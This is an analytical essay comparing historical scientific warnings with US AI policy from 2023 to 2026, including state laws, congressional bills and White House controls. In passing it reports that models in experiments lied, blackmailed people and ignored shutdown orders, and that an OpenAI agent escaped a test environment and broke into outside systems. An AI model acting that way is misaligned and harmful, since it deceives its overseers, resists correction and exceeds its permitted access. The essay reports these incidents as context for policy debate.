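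The National Academies committee also found that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer reflects the world's stockpiles. Some had assumed that a country would fire everything it had, when about half is more likely. For future models, the committee proposed baseline wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and a single detonation. It ran no models and did not estimate how cold any of these wars would make the planet. Instead, it recommended that American agencies support projects to compare and assess existing models. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027, the first by the UN since 1988.

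The next round of research may not end the dispute, because some of the people doing it would again have a stake in the answer. The committee wants the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, to convene experts to write more realistic war scenarios. Ross complains that scientists at these laboratories do not work with the university researchers who have studied the subject for decades. But the scenarios would be hard to write well without the laboratories, which have much more money and probably know more about targeting.

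The 1983 warning about nuclear winter clearly led to research, but its effect on arsenals is much harder to identify. The danger of a huge nuclear war fell because the Cold War ended, the Soviet Union collapsed and the two sides signed treaties to reduce their weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev said years later that the research had spurred him to act, but he had many other reasons to want arms control, including the cost of the weapons. After the Cold War, scientists and policymakers largely lost interest in nuclear winter for almost two decades.

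American war planners do not seem to have taken the warning into account. Ross reports that the Defense Department's assessments of nuclear strikes have covered only immediate effects, such as blast and local fallout. The United States is also developing a missile that it expects to keep in service until around 2075. The warning had more influence on countries without nuclear weapons. The prospect of severe climatic disruption was an important argument for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, though no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

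Waiting for settled science would have been a poor plan here. More than forty years after the warning, researchers still disagree about how much smoke would rise, so scientists who waited for agreement would have stayed silent through the last years of the Cold War, when the danger was greatest. But Sagan's request depended on the answer to that question. If less smoke rose than he thought, a country might survive its own first strike, and his argument would lose much of its force. Teller could therefore oppose the policy just by pointing out the uncertainty. Asking the Pentagon to study the climate effects of its war plans would have been harder to oppose this way, though it would also have demanded much less.

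### Molecular nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler made molecular nanotechnology famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined tiny machines called assemblers that could bond atoms precisely and build almost anything the laws of nature allow. He expected enormous benefits, but warned that self-copying machines might spread out of control and that governments might use the technology for war or oppression. He wrote mainly for the general public and asked it to prepare, but didn't press for any particular law. He published his main technical book, *Nanosystems*, six years later.

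*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote in 2017 for Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), describes what happened next. Drexler and his supporters went to the popular media before they had done much technical work, and got a lot of attention. This irritated chemists, who thought an idea without scientific backing was getting more notice than their real work. Some also wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. Drexler's supporters made matters worse by dismissing mainstream research in the field where they might have found recruits and funding, and established scientists worked to keep them out.

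Muehlhauser saw the same pattern in cryonics, the practice of preserving dead people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. According to one cryonicist's history, which Muehlhauser warns may be biased, cryobiologists changed their society's bylaws to block cryonicists from joining and threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels.

The US government started a large nanotechnology programme, but Drexler had little part in it. President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and President Bush signed a law in 2003 that made it more secure. The money went mostly to chemistry and materials science, which looked more feasible than assemblers. Most people now use "nanotechnology", a word Drexler did much to popularise, to mean that kind of research. In December 2003 the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed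 an exchange between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who argued that assemblers could not work.

This history is weak evidence that Drexler should have published the technical case first. Muehlhauser is very unsure that the publicity made much difference, and says his account is a rough impression from limited reading. Doubts about whether assemblers are possible could explain the field's slow growth on their own. Chemists who thought the machines impossible would have been unlikely to give Drexler a leading role in their programme even if he had been polite.

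The government would probably have paid for research on very small structures even without Drexler's warnings, since chemists, physicists and companies all wanted it. The excitement he created may have made the programme larger or started it sooner. If assemblers are impossible, ignoring him did little harm, and the campaign mostly hurt him and his followers. If they are possible, the quarrel left very few people studying a serious danger. Muehlhauser's survey cannot settle whether assemblers are possible.

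### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, and the worry is that they might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium.

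In December 2024 a group of scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, together with a 299-page technical report. The group included two Nobel laureates, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. A mirror bacterium could digest fewer of the nutrients around it, but they thought a sufficiently robust one might thrive anyway. They estimated that the ability to make one was at least ten years away. Several of them had once considered mirror organisms a long-term goal, but their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

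Scientists inferred the danger of mirror bacteria from known biology, since the organisms did not exist and could not be tested. Their request was correspondingly narrow. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some of the signatories acknowledge that many breakthroughs came from scientists' freedom to follow their curiosity. They asked their colleagues to give up only research that could lead to mirror bacteria. Other research on mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, could continue.

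Few people stood to lose much from the warning about mirror bacteria. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who gave it did not believe anyone was still actively trying to make the bacteria. But some scientists had recently been working towards it with public money. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation had awarded two grants, worth a total of nearly $4 million, to design, build and "safely deploy" synthetic mirror cells. The Service also reported interest in the European Union and China, but could not verify how much either had spent.

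Institutions responded quickly. Several American funders confirmed they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester held talks or meetings on the subject, and the National Academies ran a workshop. Some of this activity came from the authors themselves, who were convening meetings through a new organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The fund had asked the National Academies for the workshop. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, published a brief concluding that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

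The most concrete response came from the US government nineteen months after the warning. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in certain ways, and a footnote says this includes creating mirror organisms. The footnote gives no reason, so the link to the 2024 warning is an inference, though a reasonable one because the same government had funded work towards mirror cells in 2019. The policy carries out a presidential order about gain-of-function research, which enhances pathogens, so the warning was available when officials were writing rules in response to a different controversy.

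The policy leaves large gaps. Banning privately funded work would take further legislation, and American funding rules do not bind laboratories funded by other governments. The policy also generally permits purely computational research. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to explain how they will apply it. But a government can revise a funding policy more easily than a law if mirror bacteria turn out to be harmless.

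Later the same month, researchers at RAND set out a broader plan in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). They argue that governments have to act before the first mirror organism exists, because they expect few reliable warning signs and containment may already be impossible once somebody succeeds. They want the United States to start by collaborating openly with China and other scientific powers and developing shared assessments of the risk. The July policy may make this harder, since it also bars federal money for life sciences research in "countries of concern", which probably include China. It still allows other forms of collaboration, but joint research is one of the more natural ways for scientists in rival countries to start trusting each other.

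Kalra and colleagues at RAND also recognise that a warning can make a technology attractive. Some governments might pursue mirror life because they think they could control it as a weapon. The team still favours openness, because the materials and skills exist in many countries and secrecy would not work. They ask American officials to avoid statements that could start a competition, and to commit to not developing mirror life even if they suspect that another country is doing so. A companion paper, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), is devoted to how to talk about the danger.

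The request may also become harder to honour. BBC Science Focus describes two lines of research that are advancing separately, with some biologists making mirror molecules for use as drugs and others trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. Combining their results could make it feasible for people who had no part in either effort to build a mirror cell. Funders who have promised not to support mirror life will then have to decide which useful experiments come too close to it, and scientists who would never build a mirror bacterium may disagree about where to stop. Participants in the National Academies' workshop discussed how to govern the milestones that lead to a mirror cell.

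The warning has clearly changed what funders and officials say they will support, but no one knows whether it has made anyone safer. According to an estimate in the 2024 analysis, nobody would have made a mirror bacterium before the mid-2030s anyway. If that analysis is wrong, some research will have been lost, much as with recombinant DNA.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Science at the time | The request | What followed | Probably, without the warning |
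|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Little evidence, experts divided | Colleagues should pause some experiments, then follow safety rules | Full compliance with the pause, and rules that the NIH later relaxed | The same research in less careful laboratories, or perhaps a federal law |
| Nuclear winter | Early models, with the central step still in dispute | Superpowers should give up first strikes and cut arsenals | More research and strong opposition, with no clear change in US planning | Much the same arms cuts |
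| Molecular nanotechnology | Experts disagreed on whether it was possible | The public should prepare | A large programme for other research, with Drexler on the outside | A similar programme, perhaps smaller or later |
| Mirror life | Inference from known biology, with no organism to test | Researchers and funders should avoid one goal | Refusals by funders and a ban on US federal money | No mirror bacterium yet, but possibly more public money for making one |

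Four cases cannot show how often early warnings succeed. Even if the four were a random sample and two had clearly gone well, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. They are not a random sample, because people write about warnings that became famous and rarely about a scientist who wrote to a ministry and got no reply. Successful self-restraint may be unusual. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six somewhat comparable cases in which scientists or companies tried to reduce a technology's risks with little government involvement, and judged such efforts rare.

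Other cases could give a different impression. The research group AI Impacts collects examples of early action on risks, including that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who had patented the nuclear chain reaction by 1934. He saw that it could make explosives and, years before anyone could build a bomb, persuaded the British War Office to keep the patent secret so that others would not learn of the danger. Secrecy did not prevent nuclear weapons, but the attempt may have had little downside.

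With that caution, the scientists in the two cases that got the response they wanted, recombinant DNA and mirror life, made narrow requests of people who could carry them out, mainly other scientists and their funders. A funder can enforce a rule by adding it to its grant conditions. Sagan needed presidents and generals to act, and there was never one obvious person who could approve what Drexler asked for.

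Berg had also given up an experiment of his own, and some of the scientists who warned about mirror life had given up a long-term ambition. That made it hard for colleagues to dismiss them as outsiders who disliked science, as chemists could dismiss Drexler. But both warnings may have persuaded scientists simply because most of them had little to give up. There are too few cases to separate the two explanations.

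The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several conditions that seem to make self-restraint more likely, including a small field, an obvious danger, support from well-qualified scientists and from gatekeepers such as journals, and a government that looks ready to step in. Recombinant DNA research met most of these conditions. Sagan also had distinguished colleagues and an obvious danger, but the scientists who believed in nuclear winter did not control the missiles, so they could achieve far less by agreeing among themselves than geneticists could.

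Who benefits from a policy also matters. Muehlhauser's survey includes one great success, neoliberalism, the movement for free markets and limited government. Its founders began meeting in 1938 and spent decades cultivating academics and journalists, so they had proposals ready when the economic crises of the 1970s discredited their rivals. But Muehlhauser thinks the biggest single reason they succeeded may be that their policies suited large companies and rich people, who paid to promote them. Nobody expected to make a fortune from mirror bacteria, whereas the weapons laboratories had a great deal to lose if Sagan won the argument, so better preparation might not have helped him.

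Both successful and failed warnings received publicity, so publicity alone does not explain the difference. Berg thought that the many journalists at Asilomar helped, because they kept it from looking like a secret meeting. The scientists who warned about mirror life also sought attention, but they released their technical report alongside the warning, so critics had something to examine. Sagan and Drexler reached the public before most experts could examine their evidence, and both met fierce resistance. Publishing the technical case first is sensible, but these cases only weakly support it, because military interests could explain the resistance to Sagan, and doubts about feasibility could explain the resistance to Drexler.

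The science was unsettled for recombinant DNA, nuclear winter and mirror life alike, but the three cases differed in whether more research could settle it safely. For recombinant DNA it could, so a pause had a natural end. Scientists could begin with cautious experiments, watch what happened and loosen the rules. Researchers can improve their models of nuclear winter, but the only complete test is a nuclear war. They can study the components of mirror life and run experiments on ordinary bacteria, but the most direct test would be to make the organism they are trying to avoid. If researchers in these last two fields wait for proof before warning governments, it may come only with the catastrophe.

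## AI policy from 2023 to 2026 as a test

Governments began asking about the dangers of AI while researchers were still arguing over when to approach them. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, in 2023 OpenAI openly called for licensing powerful models, the European Union rushed to extend its AI Act to generative AI, and governments held a summit on AI safety. Flynn's 2017 advice to wait was little help to a researcher once an official had called. The dispute shifted to money and staff, and to whether the next donation should pay for more research or for someone to meet legislators.

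The years since then offer a test of both views, but the results are hard to interpret because advocacy, research and the abilities of AI systems all grew at the same time.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small group that lobbied the US Congress for laws against catastrophic risks from AI. In his seven-post series *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), he argued that people worried about these risks were doing far too much research and far too little advocacy.

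He estimated that the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates worked on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. Using organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, he counted people with titles such as "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or engagement as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did. He left out government employees, most professors, people working on technical safety, and anyone who seemed to want no regulation at all.

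The count is rough, and readers can't check Green-Lowe's judgements about who works on what because he kept the list private. He left out CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs soon. Counting them as advocates would lower the ratio of researchers to advocates to 3.1. He also left out 22 people at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and counting them as researchers would raise the ratio to 4.0. To allow for the advocacy that researchers do, Green-Lowe assumed that they spent a tenth of their time on it and were half as effective as professional advocates, which still left 2.8 researchers per advocate. A ratio of about three to one is therefore believable.

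Green-Lowe thinks this ratio is backwards because advocates are closer to the goal of changing AI companies' incentives. A law that penalises reckless developers does this directly. Persuading legislators to pass the law is one step away, drafting it is two, and commenting on somebody else's proposal is three. A paper that only sorts concepts or makes a forecast is four steps away, and it achieves nothing unless other people complete the steps in between. He compares researchers to surveyors. A full-time surveyor is worth hiring when there are a thousand builders, but if only two people are available, both should be putting up walls.

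The comparison is a little unfair to research, because a surveyor's work helps one site, whereas advocates in any country can use a published paper for years. But Green-Lowe had good evidence that many officials lacked knowledge that researchers already had. In December 2024, he met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a congressman's district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is.

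### Whether the groundwork is done

Green-Lowe accepted that a new field needs abstract research, but he thought AI governance had enough of it by 2025. In 2023, Muehlhauser was still tentative about his policy ideas, but Green-Lowe thought it was no longer appropriate to be tentative about most AI policies. Researchers understood why current training methods can give AI systems goals that nobody intended. In experiments, models had lied, blackmailed people and ignored orders to shut down. He argued that this was enough to justify some regulation, whether superintelligence arrived in 2027 or 2047. At a minimum, he wanted a company to consult an outside party, such as an insurer, auditor or regulator, before deploying a billion-dollar model.

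That is a strong argument for having some regulation, but a weaker one for his further claim that almost any policy would improve on the status quo. Green-Lowe listed eleven "orphaned" policies, which researchers had proposed but nobody was promoting. One reader judged three of them robustly good and a fourth good but not on the critical path, and thought another might create a false sense of security. This is only one person's opinion, but if it is roughly right, advocates who had adopted the whole list would have spent most of their time on policies of doubtful value.

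Other readers defended research by pointing to Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027*, which the US vice president had read. One argued that most of the effort behind it went into research, which was essential to its success. Another argument was that good research could win over scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, who has more influence than a large number of advocates. Green-Lowe replied that the scenario itself was advocacy, with the research on a secondary page for anyone still interested, and that the tenth famous computer scientist to join a cause adds much less than the first.

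Another participant said that a vice president who has read something is still far from changing his priorities. The participant wanted the scenario's team to spend more time meeting officials and less on further research, but thought that years of research had prepared the team to answer questions that ordinary lobbyists can't, such as why developers can't simply program in the goals they want. *AI 2027* is therefore a poor example of research and advocacy competing.

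### The Center for AI Policy runs out of money

CAIP closed in 2025 for lack of funds. In two years, its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. A former employee who wrote about the closure admitted that nobody really knew what CAIP had achieved, since it was mainly building relationships for later. The employee partly blamed CAIP, saying it had hired too quickly and lacked a clear direction. Two members of the founding team had left early. But the employee also thought funders had set the bar for advocacy too high.

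Two of Green-Lowe's seven posts are about those funders. He says their staff are mostly academic researchers and that they assess grants too informally. Baum made a similar complaint about expertise in 2019. Both men were disappointed applicants, but their criticisms could still be right.

People usually defend the funders by arguing that failed research mostly wastes effort, while failed advocacy can do lasting harm. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* accepts this as the standard argument, as did the former CAIP employee. The argument is good when there is plenty of time, but if transformative AI may arrive within five years, two years of unread papers use up a large part of the time left for changing policy. Funders may also notice this loss less, because people can trace a bad law to the group that promoted it, but nobody gets blamed when a good law is never proposed.

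The former employee estimated that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5%. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1% to 15%. The $800 million includes technical research, so the 2.5% does not show how donors divide money between governance research and advocacy.

### The 2026 case for political will

The head of CeSIA took up Green-Lowe's ratio in mid-2026 and proposed moving to one advocate per researcher, or even three. He tells readers to discount his views because his organisation does advocacy. He argues that useful safety measures already exist, and that companies don't adopt them because too few policymakers believe there is a serious problem. He guesses that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

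He sorts policymakers into four levels, from lowest to highest: those who have heard that serious people are worried, those who are convinced, those who push for safety, and champions, who push for it even when it does them some harm. By his count, 40 members of Congress, or about 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and roughly three were champions. He adds that the number who had discussed these topics has doubled about every 5.5 months since early 2023, when it was "a handful". That rate can't be right for the whole period, because going from five members to forty takes only three doublings, or about one every thirteen months.

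Another of his figures needed correcting: he found the word "takeover" in only one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. A reader used an AI model to search for the idea instead of the word, and found 108 submissions, or 7%, that raised loss of control or something similar. The head of CeSIA then had a model check the submissions most likely to discuss human extinction or disempowerment, and counted about nine that did. Officials reading the submissions would therefore have seen concerns about loss of control fairly often, but almost never a discussion of extinction or disempowerment.

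His essay opens with a February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk. The organisers asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, and 58 people chose up to three each. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy ranked highest. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of fourteen. It was a good question because it asked about additional resources, but one critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular set of views. "Policy and governance" also includes research, so the answers don't show that these leaders would move money from governance research to lobbying.

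The best replies to the essay defended particular kinds of research. One reader pointed out that today's methods of testing AI may stop working on systems that keep learning after release, so advocates who get those tests written into law might do harm. The head of CeSIA replied that managing risk includes noticing when methods start to fail, and that companies won't release the necessary data unless the law makes them. He is probably right about the data, but his reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a law can keep requiring a test long after researchers stop trusting it.

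A professional advocate who had worked in corporate lobbying also replied. Companies there had an enormous amount of data about their audiences and used it to decide when and how to approach officials. The advocate agreed that the field should shift towards advocacy, but thought research on audiences would make each hour of advocacy more effective.

The essay's own estimates also suggest that research would still be useful. It cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who had put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carried on roughly as it was, and 7% under a strong international agreement to slow down. Greenblatt commented that he now expected a smaller reduction, and the head of CeSIA updated the second figure to 19%. A nearly ideal version of the agreement would, on the same estimates, roughly halve the remaining risk. These are one person's guesses, but if they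 are roughly right, political will could lower the risk by 26 percentage points, and designing and running the agreement well could lower it by nearly another ten. The head of CeSIA thinks good implementation depends largely on political will, but willing governments would still need to know how to check for cheating.

He also wrote that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had opened a brief window of attention. So far the attention has lasted, and it grew over the following months, as it had after the public warnings of 2023 that Ó hÉigeartaigh thought had come too early. The head of CeSIA also doubted that any warning sign would be convincing enough in time, a view that an incident at OpenAI tested within weeks.

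### State laws and the bills in Congress

State laws are the advocates' best example. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier models, the most capable AI systems. California and New York did so in 2025, before Anthropic's Mythos model raised alarm about hacking and while the federal government, CSIS reports, was opposing state regulation. New capabilities and security worries therefore explain little about why these laws passed.

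The head of CeSIA gives much of the credit to two legislators who cared a lot, Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York. An advocacy group, the Secure AI Project, co-sponsored Wiener's bill and worked closely with Bores. California's governor had vetoed a stronger bill of Wiener's in 2024, but that defeat did not prevent the later success. Earlier research and company practice also helped. CSIS sees a consensus emerging on safety frameworks, which are companies' written plans for managing severe risks. Leading companies had been publishing these voluntarily since 2023, so legislators could require something that already existed.

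Congress has found it much harder to act. Its members introduced more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024 and passed none, according to Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, which cites a count by the Brennan Center. On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reported that lawyers at DLA Piper thought the draft's rules for large developers drew on the laws in California, New York and Illinois. If so, advocates who had won in the states also influenced Congress indirectly.

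In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face. OpenAI said on 21 July that it was responsible, and Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models the same day, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Two days later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act. The bill came seven weeks after the draft, which the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject.

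The draft came out about six weeks before the incident, so the incident cannot explain why it existed. The incident may have hastened the bill's introduction, although two days is too short to write a bill. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows well, because the sponsors already had a text and cosponsors from both parties when the incident drew attention. But the window did not produce a law. Several bills from the same package cleared the House Science Committee that summer, and none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

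By December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared for the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further than the revised FRONTIER Act because it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None would override stronger state laws.

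That last point reversed the June draft, which would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Civil society groups immediately attacked the proposed suspension, including Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions. Their opposition, along with the summer's events, probably helped change the sponsors' minds. If so, it was a success for advocacy, but mostly by organisations that Green-Lowe would not have counted because they do not specialise in AI.

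### What the White House did

The strictest federal controls came from the executive branch. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes how they developed. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but companies now have good reason to seek approval before releasing a model.

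New capabilities and security concerns best explain these controls. The government acted two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos, and it used a tool designed for national security. Even the head of CeSIA grants that Mythos, together with a meeting between Anthropic and the White House, may have done more to make officials aware of cyber risks than all civil society organisations combined.

The episode still gives some support to the case for preparing policies in advance. Officials improvised with export controls, which were not designed for judging whether a model is safe to release. Before it closed, CAIP had drafted a licensing law with independent audits. There is no sign that the administration would have used the draft, but by June 2026 CAIP had no staff left to offer it.

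The White House's voluntary agreement with AI companies is harder to explain. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. Two days later President Trump called the claim that AI would take over the world a "hoax". Yet on 29 September he signed safety commitments with leading companies. In December, Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that six of the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

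The company heads' requests probably did more than professional advocates to bring this about. But the idea of outside audits was much older. Green-Lowe had promoted it in 2025, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft included it. So researchers and advocates seem to have contributed some of the content, while the pressure to act came from the companies and the summer's events. The companies also had some control over the terms, since they could refuse to sign.

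### Parties and elections

Funders had feared that advocacy would make AI a partisan issue, and people who discussed Green-Lowe's series disagreed about whether it already had. One thought advocates had caused lasting Republican opposition by working with the Biden administration, which issued an executive order on AI in 2023 that President Trump revoked in 2025. Green-Lowe thought it was careless to back an order that lacked Republican support, but he attributed the opposition mainly to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject whatever Biden had done.

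Later events suggest the damage was limited. The FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives one count of the members of Congress who had spoken publicly about AGI or loss of control: 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats. In an Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, though its title suggests the institute sympathizes with that view.

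Public support does not explain when governments acted, because polls had shown it for some time without much effect. Voters may care about AI without choosing a candidate because of it, and companies can spend money to defeat candidates who want to regulate them. The AI industry openly campaigned against Bores when he ran for Congress, and he lost by about four points. A reader of the political-will essay said that people had expected him to lose by ten or fifteen, and concluded that the attacks had backfired. That may be true, but other legislators may mainly notice that a sponsor of AI regulation lost.

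### Where the next dollar should go

Green-Lowe suggested that the value of work on AI governance is roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. He used the formula to show that good ideas are worthless if nobody promotes them. It also implies that advocacy is worthless without good ideas. If the proposals do more harm than good, Q is negative and more advocacy makes things worse, which was essentially Flynn's worry.

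The formula also shows why a ratio of three to one can't settle where the next dollar should go. Suppose that a proposal has a 50% chance of being right (Q) and a 10% chance of becoming law (P). A right law does 1,000 units of good, and a wrong one does nothing. The work is then worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 50 units. A donor can pay for either a few more researchers or a few more advocates. These two invented cases start with the same staff, three researchers for every advocate:

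| | Effect of more researchers | Gain | Effect of more advocates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals are ready but few officials have heard of them | Q rises to 51% | 1 | P rises to 11% | 5 |
| Officials are listening but the details are unsettled | Q rises to 56% | 6 | P rises to 10.2% | 1 |

The money should go wherever it produces the larger percentage increase. A count of staff does not reveal either percentage.

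Three researchers to one advocate could even be the ideal ratio. Nobody has measured how much adding researchers raises Q or adding advocates raises P, but suppose that 1% more researchers would raise Q by 0.3%, 1% more advocates would raise P by 0.1%, and everyone earns the same. With three times as many researchers as advocates, the money for 1% more researchers would pay for 3% more advocates. Either choice would raise the total by 0.3%, so moving money between them would gain nothing. If 1% more advocates raised P by 0.3% instead, the best ratio would be one to one.

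Arguments about advocacy and research often rely on averages, which can be a poor guide to the value of one more advocate or paper. ControlAI's small team won more than 100 signatures from British parliamentarians, but the next advocate hired may be less able or may meet lawmakers who are harder to persuade. The former CAIP employee reported a view that skilled people whom funders can trust may be scarcer than money. Averages can also make research look worse than it is. Even if most governance papers go unread, a paper on a question that is holding up a bill could be very valuable.

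Congress now faces several questions of that kind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require the government to assess frontier models before release. The strength of that requirement would depend on the staffing of CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. The framework relies on private assessors, an industry that would have to start from scratch. Because there are only about five leading companies, government testers might be faster and more independent. The framework also makes developers liable for severe harm, but only as a general principle that courts could not yet apply. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical AI governance, had already argued that regulatory proposals urgently needed such research to work.

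Green-Lowe ranked commentary on other people's proposals three steps from the goal. He said such commentary could be effective only once competent advocates were promoting a well-drafted proposal and powerful politicians were listening. Those conditions were largely missing at the federal level for much of 2025. The three bills come much closer to meeting them, so by his reasoning, research on how to staff the new regulator or define liability is worth more now than when he wrote. Another general paper on whether AI might be dangerous would add much less.
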